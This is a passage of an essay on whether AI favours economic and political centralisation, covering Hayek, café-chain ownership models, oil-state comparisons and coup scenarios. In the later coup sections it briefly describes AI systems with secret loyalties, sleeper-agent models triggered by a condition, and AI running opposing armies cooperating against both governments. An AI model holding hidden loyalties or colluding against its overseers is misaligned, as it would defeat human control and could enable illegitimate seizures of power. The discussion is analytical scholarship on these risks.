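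Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already argued that this approach mistook the problem. Anyone who had all the numbers could solve the equations by logic, but no one person ever has them all. Hayek accepted that a body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in knowledge of a particular time and place, such as that a machine is standing idle or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts change constantly, and they drop out of official statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

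That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied that information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why.

Hayek asked who should plan an economy, not whether anyone should. He considered planning by one authority, by many separate people, or by organised industries. He called the last a halfway house and equated it with monopoly. This third possibility matters most for AI, since a few very large companies could centralise much of an economy without any government intending it.

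Herbert Simon described a different limit in 1955. People can reason about only so much at once, so even if every shopkeeper could send everything they knew to headquarters, nobody there could take it all in. An organisation therefore has to divide its decisions among many people. Central planners faced this limit as well as the earlier problem that local people could not hand over all they knew.

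### Soviet planning and the missing computer network

The Soviet Union looks like the obvious test of Lange's proposal. In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, as it is now known, a method for getting the most out of limited resources that later won him a Nobel Prize. Pentland writes in *AI's missing ingredient* (2025) that the Soviet Union adopted Kantorovich's system to manage its economy and that the experiment failed catastrophically.

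This overstates what happened. Soviet planners used Kantorovich's methods for limited problems such as transport routes, but they still drew up the national plan mainly by comparing the supply of each major good with the demand for it. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning, which worried Washington enough for the CIA to set up a task force. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay defending Hayek against AI enthusiasts, puts the network's budget at more than $1 trillion in today's money. The Soviet authorities would not pay for it, so nobody has tried to run a whole industrial economy the way Lange suggested.

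The Soviet government had to set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates, according to a foreword to Mises's essay from a publisher that promotes his ideas. A faster computer would not have solved everything. Factory managers often hid spare capacity, because a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, and the computer would have worked from the same false reports. With AI, unlike with Glushkov's network, a planner who has cameras and sensors in the factory might not need to ask the manager.

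### Harari on dictatorship, Acemoglu on power

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, applied the economists' argument to governments. He described democracies and dictatorships as different systems for processing data. In the twentieth century nobody could process enough information in one place, which was one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. Harari argued that AI might reverse this because machine learning works better with more data. A government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records would have a huge advantage in medical research over countries that kept such data private.

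The genetic database is a weaker example than it looks, because it reveals general and lasting patterns, which Hayek was already willing to leave to experts. It would not reveal that a lorry is leaving half empty this afternoon. Harari also assumed that AI would probably always obey its masters. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his later book, gives a less one-sided picture. In it, totalitarian centres receive more information than they can handle and make damaging mistakes that they have no means of correcting, and AI itself is hard to control.

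But if Harari was right in 2018, central control would no longer have to make a country poorer, which would remove the main reason Caplan gave for communist leaders losing faith in it.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) responded to a more hopeful version of the same idea, that AI would let a benevolent state plan the economy. He doubted that AI could do this, because markets create new information as conditions change rather than just processing what already exists. But he was more concerned about power. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s. Acemoglu argued that this happened because Stalin, who had enough information, used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, not because he had failed to calculate the right allocations.

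Acemoglu then applied Hayek's argument to private companies. In 2023 he saw generative AI being led by Google and Microsoft, which were both in the business of centralising information. If much of humanity came to rely on the same model, a market economy might no longer keep knowledge dispersed. He therefore thought people who agreed with Hayek about decentralisation might have to support regulation, which Hayek's followers usually opposed.

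### Who should own the café

Harari and Acemoglu disagree about how much central control AI makes possible, but neither says exactly when central control would work better than local control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) propose conditions for this in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, and one of their examples is a café chain. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in a neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds.

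Ownership matters because it affects what each party could earn without the others. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, so she can bargain for more and has a stronger reason to put in effort.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join. The three parties, headquarters and two managers, can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager joins before headquarters and can only work alone, because the managers cannot cooperate without it. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last.

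The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ (lambda), is the gain from coordination. A manager's extra effort produces λ times as much when headquarters directs both cafés together as when it works with hers alone. The second, α (alpha), is the share, from 0 to 1, of her effort's ordinary value that she could obtain without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of her work is worth v when she and headquarters run only her café. If she owns the café, the hour brings her v/6 for working with headquarters and αv/2 for what she could do alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour brings her λv/6 and nothing for working alone, since she would have no café. What she gets when all three work together is the same either way. She therefore has more reason to put in effort under central ownership if

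λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, so coordination must raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60%. If she can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Owning both cafés never weakens headquarters' incentive to invest, so if central ownership doesn't weaken the managers' incentive either, it is clearly more productive. If λ were only 1.4, the managers would put in less effort under central ownership, but the extra investment by headquarters might still make up for that. A value below the threshold therefore doesn't show that local ownership is better.

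The example so far assumes that headquarters can run any café it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek's objection by supposing that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, it can use only her café. Local ownership always does better in this version, because owning the second café gives headquarters no additional reason to invest, while the manager loses the income she could have earned alone.

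AI could change the result by making the knowledge transferable. It can learn from sales records, transcripts of conversations and recordings of how skilled people work. A local shopkeeper might once have been the only one who knew how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now infer such preferences from checkout data. Once headquarters can hold both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, central ownership again does better whenever λ > 1 + 3α.

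### How much headquarters can take in

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Simon's limit. Suppose the chain has N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them. Central ownership does better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the part in brackets is about 1.24. If headquarters can process only two cafés, N/K is 5 and the threshold is about 6.2, which few businesses would reach. If it can process five, the threshold falls to about 2.5, and if it can process all ten, to about 1.24. AI raises K because it can read far more than a person. In 2025, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, some models could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once.

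This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. A chain with λ = 3 that can process only two cafés falls well short of 6.2, but central ownership might still suit it better, because the formula leaves out what headquarters gains by owning all ten cafés.

The steep fall in the threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that if headquarters owns a café but can't process it, the manager's effort earns nothing in her dealings with headquarters. A real head office would probably let such a café carry on as usual. If the café then produced its ordinary value, the threshold would be 1 + (N/K) × α(N+1)/(N−1), and it would fall only from about 2.2 to 1.24. More processing capacity would still favour the centre, but by much less.

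Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any actual company, so their model shows what could shift decisions towards headquarters but not how close any industry is to that shift.

### The evidence from shops

The model leads Brynjolfsson and Hitzig to expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their best evidence on autonomy is from Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain that introduced a computer system in the 1980s. The system forecast the number of customers and instructed each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

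Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and by 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically. Staff at headquarters, not store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes what this could mean for a town. Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year in Independence, Iowa, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. The mayor said the town had not felt able to refuse the store, because Walmart would otherwise have built in a neighbouring town and residents would have driven there.

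National figures also show sales shifting to larger firms. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% now. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also grow larger, mainly in sales rather than employment.

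Most of these changes happened before generative AI, and some began before shops had computers. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that small independent firms' share of retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. Car ownership, cheap imports and lenient merger policy could all have contributed. Firms that expect to grow may also spend more on computers, so the link between technology and firm size doesn't show which came first.

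Another weakness of the concentration figures is that they measure who makes the sales, not who makes the decisions. A large chain may give its managers more freedom than a firm with two shops does. Only the case studies show local managers losing control, and a researcher looking for examples of centralisation would naturally choose companies like these. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig left it to future research to test directly whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise decisions.

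They did have one example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic let one of its language models make all the key decisions for a small online store. The model made some absurd choices, and the store did not make a profit. This was a single early trial, so it is weak evidence of what later systems could do.

### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepted that AI could centralise organisations in this way but argued that it could equally decentralise them. His first objection was that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A franchise company knows how to advertise and manage suppliers, whereas much of a local manager's job is already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes everyone's know-how transferable, the franchisee may gain more than the company and decide to leave.

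AI also lets individuals do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb cites an innovation challenge experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. A restaurant owner with AI could forecast demand and manage stock the way a large chain does.

In the model, this raises α, what a manager can achieve alone. Suppose headquarters can process all ten cafés, but AI also raises α from 0.2 to 0.8. The threshold for λ then rises from about 1.24 to about 1.98. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss what happens when AI increases headquarters' capacity, but it could also strengthen the manager's side of the bargain, and the outcome depends on which side it strengthens more.

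Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, local ownership could become feasible where it was not before. They answer that the centre will still have the advantage where coordination matters greatly and managers can achieve little alone. But this assumes that α stays low, which Goldfarb disputes.

He also pointed out that coordination does not always require common ownership. Millions of small sellers use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify, a service for building online shops, for payments, logistics and data analysis, while still choosing what to sell and at what price. This is a good objection to the model, in which cafés gain fully from coordination only if headquarters owns them. But a seller who depends on Amazon for customers is less independent than a shopkeeper on a public street, because Amazon can change its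 fees or search rankings.

Goldfarb also argued that AI will probably spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He noted that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave no specific reason why AI would spread less widely, though his own forecast depended on competition among developers and on rules that allow open models. His figures measure how many people use AI, but someone who uses a model every day may have no access to the strongest model and no say in whether the owner withdraws the one they use.

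### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Goldfarb and his opponents mostly discuss who will hold existing knowledge. Cosmos Institute argues that much of the knowledge an economy needs does not exist until somebody takes a risk. When Sony was planning the Walkman, its market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. No planner could have collected data on demand for the Walkman beforehand, because people came to want one partly by seeing it.

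But Morita was at the top of Sony, and he overruled his staff. The story therefore supports having many companies that can each try something different, but it gives no particular reason to let local managers make the decisions. An economy of highly centralised firms could still produce a Walkman if the firms were independent and newcomers could enter. A single planner could in principle run experiments too, but somebody with an unpopular idea would have nowhere else to take it.

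This objection is strongest against planning a whole economy, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not predict. As one reader commented under Cosmos Institute's essay, showing that AI can't plan everything does not rule out a society much more centralised than today's. Even a giant retailer that plans everything inside its own business relies on outside markets to price land, fuel and labour.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has few examples to learn from, and a distant computer may respond too slowly. Licensing laws may still require a human doctor or pilot, and many people would want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They add that centralisation may not increase steadily, since local decisions can have an advantage in turbulent periods.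 This could be a large concession, because Hayek thought that economic problems arise only from change, and the turbulence may last a long time if AI keeps disrupting industries.

### From efficient firms to political power

Economists call an arrangement efficient when it produces a larger total, regardless of who receives it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell use the example of a wholesaler and a retailer to distinguish the size of the total from how it is shared. Revenue is the square root of the wholesaler's effort multiplied by the square root of the retailer's, and effort L costs each of them L²/2. At first both have essential knowledge, so they split the revenue equally. Because each keeps only half of what extra effort brings in, each puts in 1/4 of a unit of effort. Revenue is then 1/4, and after spending 1/32 on effort, each has a surplus of 3/32.

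Then AI gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local customers. The wholesaler can now hire the retailer for the best amount of work, half a unit, and pay just enough to cover its cost. The total surplus rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4. The wholesaler keeps all of it, and the retailer's surplus falls from 3/32 to zero. The retailer has lost bargaining power because the wholesaler now has the knowledge that made her hard to replace.

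This is a step from power to do things towards power over people, but it is far from political capture. The wholesaler controls a business relationship, not a court or a ministry. The retailer may be able to find other work, and she can still vote, sue or campaign for a new law. A hundred chains could each run their shops from headquarters and still compete fiercely for customers and staff. In the café chain model, the parties even choose central ownership together, because it leaves them with more to share.

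Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that the political effects depend less on centralisation itself than on how people hold power to account. They suggest that larger firms can lobby more effectively, and that companies whose AI selects and summarises the news could influence public debate. They also cite research that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. That research predates generative AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to their influence. The railroads Stigler studied won favourable limits on trucks without computers. In the post-communist countries, the largest firms were not the main buyers of laws.

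Capture also doesn't have to be efficient. McCormick accepted worse castings at a higher cost to break a union, and Stalin took Ukraine's grain even though this ruined the region's farms. Hayek gave reasons to expect central planning to perform badly, but a ruler who cares more about control than output may choose it anyway. If AI makes central planning work better, such a ruler gives up less output by centralising, and more moderate leaders may also find it attractive.

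Centralisation may also become harder to undo over time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that people will invest less in education if AI lowers the return on it, which could weaken democratic participation as well as their bargaining power. A firm could lose skills in a similar way. A cookie shop manager who has followed instructions from headquarters for ten years has had little practice in judging how much dough to mix, and her replacement may never have done it.

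## The argument that rulers would no longer need many people, 2025–2026

A manager loses bargaining power when headquarters no longer needs what she knows. Rulers depend on people for much more than knowledge: they need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, workers to produce goods and taxpayers to fund the state, and any of them can refuse. Three works from early 2025 argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. One describes how this could happen gradually without anyone planning it, another compares income from AI with income from oil, and the third examines how a small group could stage a coup.

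### Why coups need followers

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explained in *Seizing Power* (2014) why even an armed seizure of government depends on cooperation. A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually army officers, to take over the government by force or the threat of it. Plotters rarely command more than a fraction of the army at the start. Singh argued that most other officers care less about who governs than about being on the winning side without firing on fellow soldiers. Each does what he expects the others to do, so a coup is a coordination game, much like the one citizens face in deciding whether to resist a ruler.

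Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They often seize a broadcasting station and announce that they already control the country, which makes their claim common knowledge. Their opponents can use the same method. In February 1981, Spanish officers took the parliament in Madrid hostage. That night King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution. By the next day the coup had collapsed.

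Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and collected data on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. Attempts led from the top of the armed forces succeeded about two-thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about two-fifths, and those from the lower ranks less than a third. This fits his theory, since generals can call meetings and give orders that shape what everyone expects. But generals may attempt coups only when they already expect to win, so the figures don't prove that coordination explains their higher success rate.

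As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, that chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

Now suppose the machines are just as likely to refuse as soldiers are, but all run copies of the same model. They will all make the same decision, so the plotters need only three favourable decisions instead of ten, and the probability of getting all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Even conscientious machines like these would therefore provide much less protection than soldiers. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent either, but plotters can't know beforehand what the officers will decide, whereas they could test a copy of the model.

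### Institutions that drift without a plot

In the slow version of the argument, nobody wants to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people influence them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too.

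Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose this income unless governments redistributed it. Businesses would then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want, and strikes would achieve little.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push firms to use AI in place of people even if their managers had doubts. A company that insisted on close human supervision would be slower than its rivals and might lose customers to them. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, while few such costs apply to AI. And if people expect a skill to become worthless, they stop learning it, which gives employers even more reason to use machines.

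Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters who noticed the problem might still fail to pass laws to protect themselves, because the economy, public opinion and the state influence one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and a state that relies on taxes from AI companies has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. People might remain comfortable while losing influence over economic decisions. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

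This outcome might not be capture, because power might not end up with any one person or group. A forum essay, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, points out that gradual disempowerment could leave most power with a few people or spread it among many non-human actors.

Retired people are a problem for this argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, because pensioners vote in large numbers and most workers expect to grow old. Political rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender could reply that pensioners have always lived in societies that needed most adults to work, and that their protection depends on this. Kulveit and colleagues say that the effect of being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society where people weren't needed. That is true, but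 it also means no existing society can provide a direct test of the argument.

### Income from oil and income from AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that states invest in schools, roads and health largely because productive citizens pay taxes. They looked to oil states for the nearest thing to a test, since a government that can live on oil has less reason to make those investments. If AI produced most of a country's income, its rulers and companies would likewise lose their incentive to invest in people.

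Political scientists have studied this "resource curse" for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low, so people make fewer demands for representation, and can spend generously on supporters and the security forces.

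Countries with oil might be less democratic for some other reason, such as their history or their neighbours. Kevin Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, therefore looked at oil discoveries, which depend largely on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend thirty years later.

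Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over as much as two centuries and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the oil revenue.

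If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of oil depends on who receives the income, and the same should apply to AI. A government would gain the independence of an oil state only if it owned AI companies or taxed them heavily. Otherwise, the companies would gain that independence.

There is better evidence that the source of a government's money affects how well it serves people. Luis Martínez (2023) compared Colombian municipalities and found that extra revenue from local taxes improved public services more than the same amount from oil royalties. The municipalities shared one national constitution, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia.

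Together, these studies support a narrower claim than Drago and Laine's. Oil probably helps existing autocracies survive, and governments probably spend tax money more carefully than royalties. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil states also don't always neglect their citizens. Kuwait and Qatar provide free schooling and well-paid government jobs while allowing people little control over who rules.

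Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a similar bargain in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, and the candidate who offers voters the most attractive benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe.

AI also differs from oil in how much rulers depend on other people. Oil stays in the ground, so a government can hold an oilfield with soldiers and foreign engineers. An AI industry needs a constant supply of advanced chips and, for now, skilled researchers who can leave, which gives other people some leverage over whoever lives on AI income. But AI could also take over the work of police and soldiers, whereas even the richest oil state has to pay people to do it.

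### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about that last possibility. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military research, strategy and cyber operations, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI in 2025 was far from this level. Such systems would create three risk factors, any of which could lead to a coup, alone or in combination.

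AI could be loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants owe loyalty to a constitution as well as to their superiors, and a leader has to earn or buy their support. Forethought describes a country that buys military robots during a crisis. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles whether they should follow his orders or the law when the two conflict. In a second scenario, a popular president replaces officials with AI that prioritizes presidential directives. Some officials resign in protest, but a court allows the plan. Either leader could adopt these systems without planning a coup at the time, since every leader would like staff who follow instructions.

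An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to follow the law. Forethought considers the heads of AI projects the greatest danger, especially if AI has replaced their researchers, because a hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of systems to the next without any employee knowing. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a certain condition triggers different behaviour. These models show that hidden behaviour is possible, but not that it would survive determined testing by several independent bodies before an army used the system.

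Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. A company might keep its best model for internal use for security reasons, or a government might take sole control of it. Those with access would have expert advice that no opponent could match and would be much better able to develop weapons. They might not need to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

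Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario thus requires a plotter, or at least a leader tempted by an opportunity, while Kulveit and colleagues' requires only competition. A coup could also come much earlier, because it would require AI only in the army or in one laboratory. Most citizens might still have jobs and pay taxes when it happened. But people can recognise a coup and try to stop it more easily than a gradual drift, because a coup happens on a particular date and has a culprit, while nobody can identify the day on which a society drifted too far.

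The scenarios in Forethought's report are illustrations, not evidence, and several rely on institutions making a bad choice under pressure. A parliament could refuse to fund robots that put the president's orders above the law. But Forethought expects rivalry with other countries to push armies into adopting such systems before adequate safeguards are in place. That has some historical support, since military competition helped spread mass armies supplied by rail and, later, nuclear weapons.

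### Whether a company could overpower a state

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a company's leaders, despite having no army, could become better placed to seize a country if AI greatly speeds up AI research. In recent years the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another, a gap that makes little difference while progress is gradual. If progress became very fast, the same gap could be the difference between a useful system and a vastly more powerful one.

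Suppose, for illustration, that one number could measure capability. If it doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival has a system about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the system is eight times as capable. Cotra says repeatedly that her argument depends on whether progress ever becomes that fast, and for how long.

She describes two ways a company with a large lead in AI could gain power over a government. If people need AI to protect them from hacking, fraud and drones that other AI controls, the police and the army may come to depend on the only company whose AI is good enough. The company could then train that AI to follow the company's orders. Alternatively, it could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons in secret.

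A government would probably react to this. One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thought the state would more likely take over the AI companies, partly or fully, and then decide whom their systems obey. This would stop the company but leave control in even fewer hands. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, raised a similar worry on CBS in September 2026, saying that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by democratic governments. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an essay that quotes the interview, objects that a democratic process would first have let people decide whether anyone should build such AI.

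### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post of 26 November on the forum LessWrong that links to Forethought's newsletter, attempts to compare these dangers in numbers. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

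Heads of government play a part in over half of that total. nonplus ranks two routes highest. In one, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, and in the other, an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Their share is smaller mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. If these groups don't overlap, all the other routes account for the remaining 15 or so points.

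The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both hold would put the risk from these routes at about 11.5%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely this century, or that nobody will learn to control it, would put the risk much lower, though they might worry about other dangers.

The author combined overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it can't supply missing evidence, and small changes in the parts have a large effect on the total. If a route has four steps that must all happen, its total chance is about 6% when each step has a 50% chance and about 18% when each has a 65% chance. Hardly anyone could say whether 50% or 65% better describes their hunch about a future president.

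nonplus gives wide ranges for this reason. The 23% doesn't contradict 80,000 Hours' much lower figure for stable totalitarianism, which is a different outcome under different assumptions. Neither comes from counting past cases, because there are none.

The ranking of the routes may be more informative than the total, because it is based on a reason that people can dispute. In Cotra's scenario, a company's AI has become too powerful for the government to stop. Her disagreement with anyone who considers company leaders a small risk is therefore mostly about how fast AI will improve and how much officials will be able to see.

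### Rival holders of advanced AI

If several companies or countries have similarly capable AI, no one would have exclusive access to it, and none of them should be able to impose its will on the others. If a company planned to help a president seize power, its rivals might use their own AI to expose the plan and help defend against it.

Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be far more dangerous than several, but says that several would still leave a serious risk. A head of state needs only one supplier of robots that obey him. Competition among suppliers, as in China's market for facial recognition, may even help him, because he can turn to another supplier if one refuses.

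Rivalry between countries protects people even less from their own rulers. Stalin had powerful foreign enemies throughout his rule. Caplan credited the example of freer, richer neighbours with ending totalitarian rule, but that example took decades to work. It might not work at all on an autocracy that had overtaken the democracies in AI, as in one of nonplus's two largest routes.

Keeping rivals level with one another is also hard. Cotra notes that a close race leaves companies less time to make sure they can control their own systems. Slowing the leader would require someone with authority over all the competitors, and others could try to capture that authority too.

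### Slow adoption and clumsy robots

Organisations usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. If AI spreads slowly, governments will still need people for a long time, and people will have time to respond. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to expect faster adoption than in the past. A company that wanted computers had to hire specialists to install and protect them, whereas sufficiently capable AI could do this work and even train the staff. According to the essay, though, regulation is a very strong reason for delay.

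Slow adoption weakens the arguments about drift and AI income more than the argument about coups. A society can't stop depending on workers until AI has replaced most of them. But a coup by someone with exclusive access to a powerful system doesn't depend on anyone else adopting it, and in Cotra's second scenario the company keeps the system to itself.

Physical work may be the hardest to replace. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. The estimate doesn't cover when a robot will be able to do a soldier's or an electrician's job. Even *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post whose author expects workers to lose their bargaining power, calls the roboticist Ken Goldberg a credible sceptic of forecasts of three to five years. Goldberg has pointed out that language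 models learned from text that would take a person about 100,000 years to read, and that no comparable dataset exists for physical movement.

Surveillance requires far less robotics. Page (2026) recalls in *AI and democracy* that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, together roughly one for every 57 people in a population of about 16 million. AI could follow every citizen's messages and conversations at a fraction of the cost.

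But the Stasi's fate also shows the limits of surveillance. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, and the government had armed men ready, but they did not attack. Moscow had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the regime, and local officials were unwilling to order a massacre. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Beraja and colleagues' findings on later protests in China suggest that, with AI surveillance, the government might have arrested the organisers before the crowd formed. Once the crowd had formed, the government would still have needed people or machines that would fire on it.

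### Rulers who distrust their machines

A ruler who can't be sure what his machines will do may prefer guards whom he can watch, pay and promote. Possible secret loyalties are another reason to prefer human guards, because robots that appear to serve the president might really serve the company that made them. Cotra also considers a worse case, in which the systems running two opposing armies have aims their makers did not intend and cooperate against both governments.

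Forethought replies that the risk of disloyal AI would deter a coup only if the ruler noticed it. People might attempt a coup with AI that only appeared loyal, and hold power for a while before the AI took it from them. Human guards are also unreliable, so a ruler compares the two risks, and a paranoid one may fear his generals more than the AI. He might accept a less competent army to avoid plots against him.

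Distrust among the ruler's supporters may be a better protection. Generals and ministers would have to help install the machines that made them dispensable, and Forethought says a new ruler could replace even his closest allies. They would lose the hold over him that Myerson described, so they have good reason to refuse early. But they face the problem Weingast described, because the ruler can automate one ministry or one branch of the army at a time and reward the others for staying quiet.

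### Voters and institutions that react

People who see their influence shrinking could use what remains to secure their position. They might vote for a guaranteed income, shares in AI companies or legal limits on military AI. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) models when elites make such concessions and shows why timing matters.

Let θ (theta) be the share of national income that the rich receive, and μ (mu) the share of output that a revolution would destroy. Without a revolution, the poor receive 1 − θ. If they revolt and take everything that remains, they receive 1 − μ. In the simplest version of the model, the poor gain from revolution if θ > μ, and the rich then have to concede something to prevent it.

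AI could raise both θ and μ. Suppose θ starts at 0.4 and μ at 0.6, so nobody revolts. If AI takes over office work and moves income to its owners, θ might rise to 0.7. People would now gain from a revolution, and the rich would have to share. If AI then also replaced soldiers and police, μ might rise to 0.9 and the threat would be gone. If robots lag behind office software, as Goldberg's doubts suggest, people could lose much of their economic value but still be able, for some years, to defeat a government that ignores them. If security forces are automated first, there would be no such period.

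Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why a promise of money is not enough. The rich have reason to keep the promise only while the threat lasts, and the poor know this. In the model, the rich solve the problem by extending the vote, which gives the poor lasting control over policy. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed income is secure only if its recipients can punish a government that cuts it. The model treats the poor as a single group, which makes resistance look easier than it is.

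AI could help citizens as well as rulers. Page gives the example of Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to check the expense claims of members of parliament and publish suspicious ones. Checking all the claims by hand would have taken an enormous amount of work. But publishing a suspicious claim matters only if a court or the voters then act on it. People also can't rely on such tools if the companies behind them bias the results.

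Citizens might also not understand what was happening until it was too late. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, suggests that this danger could become irreversible early, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too.

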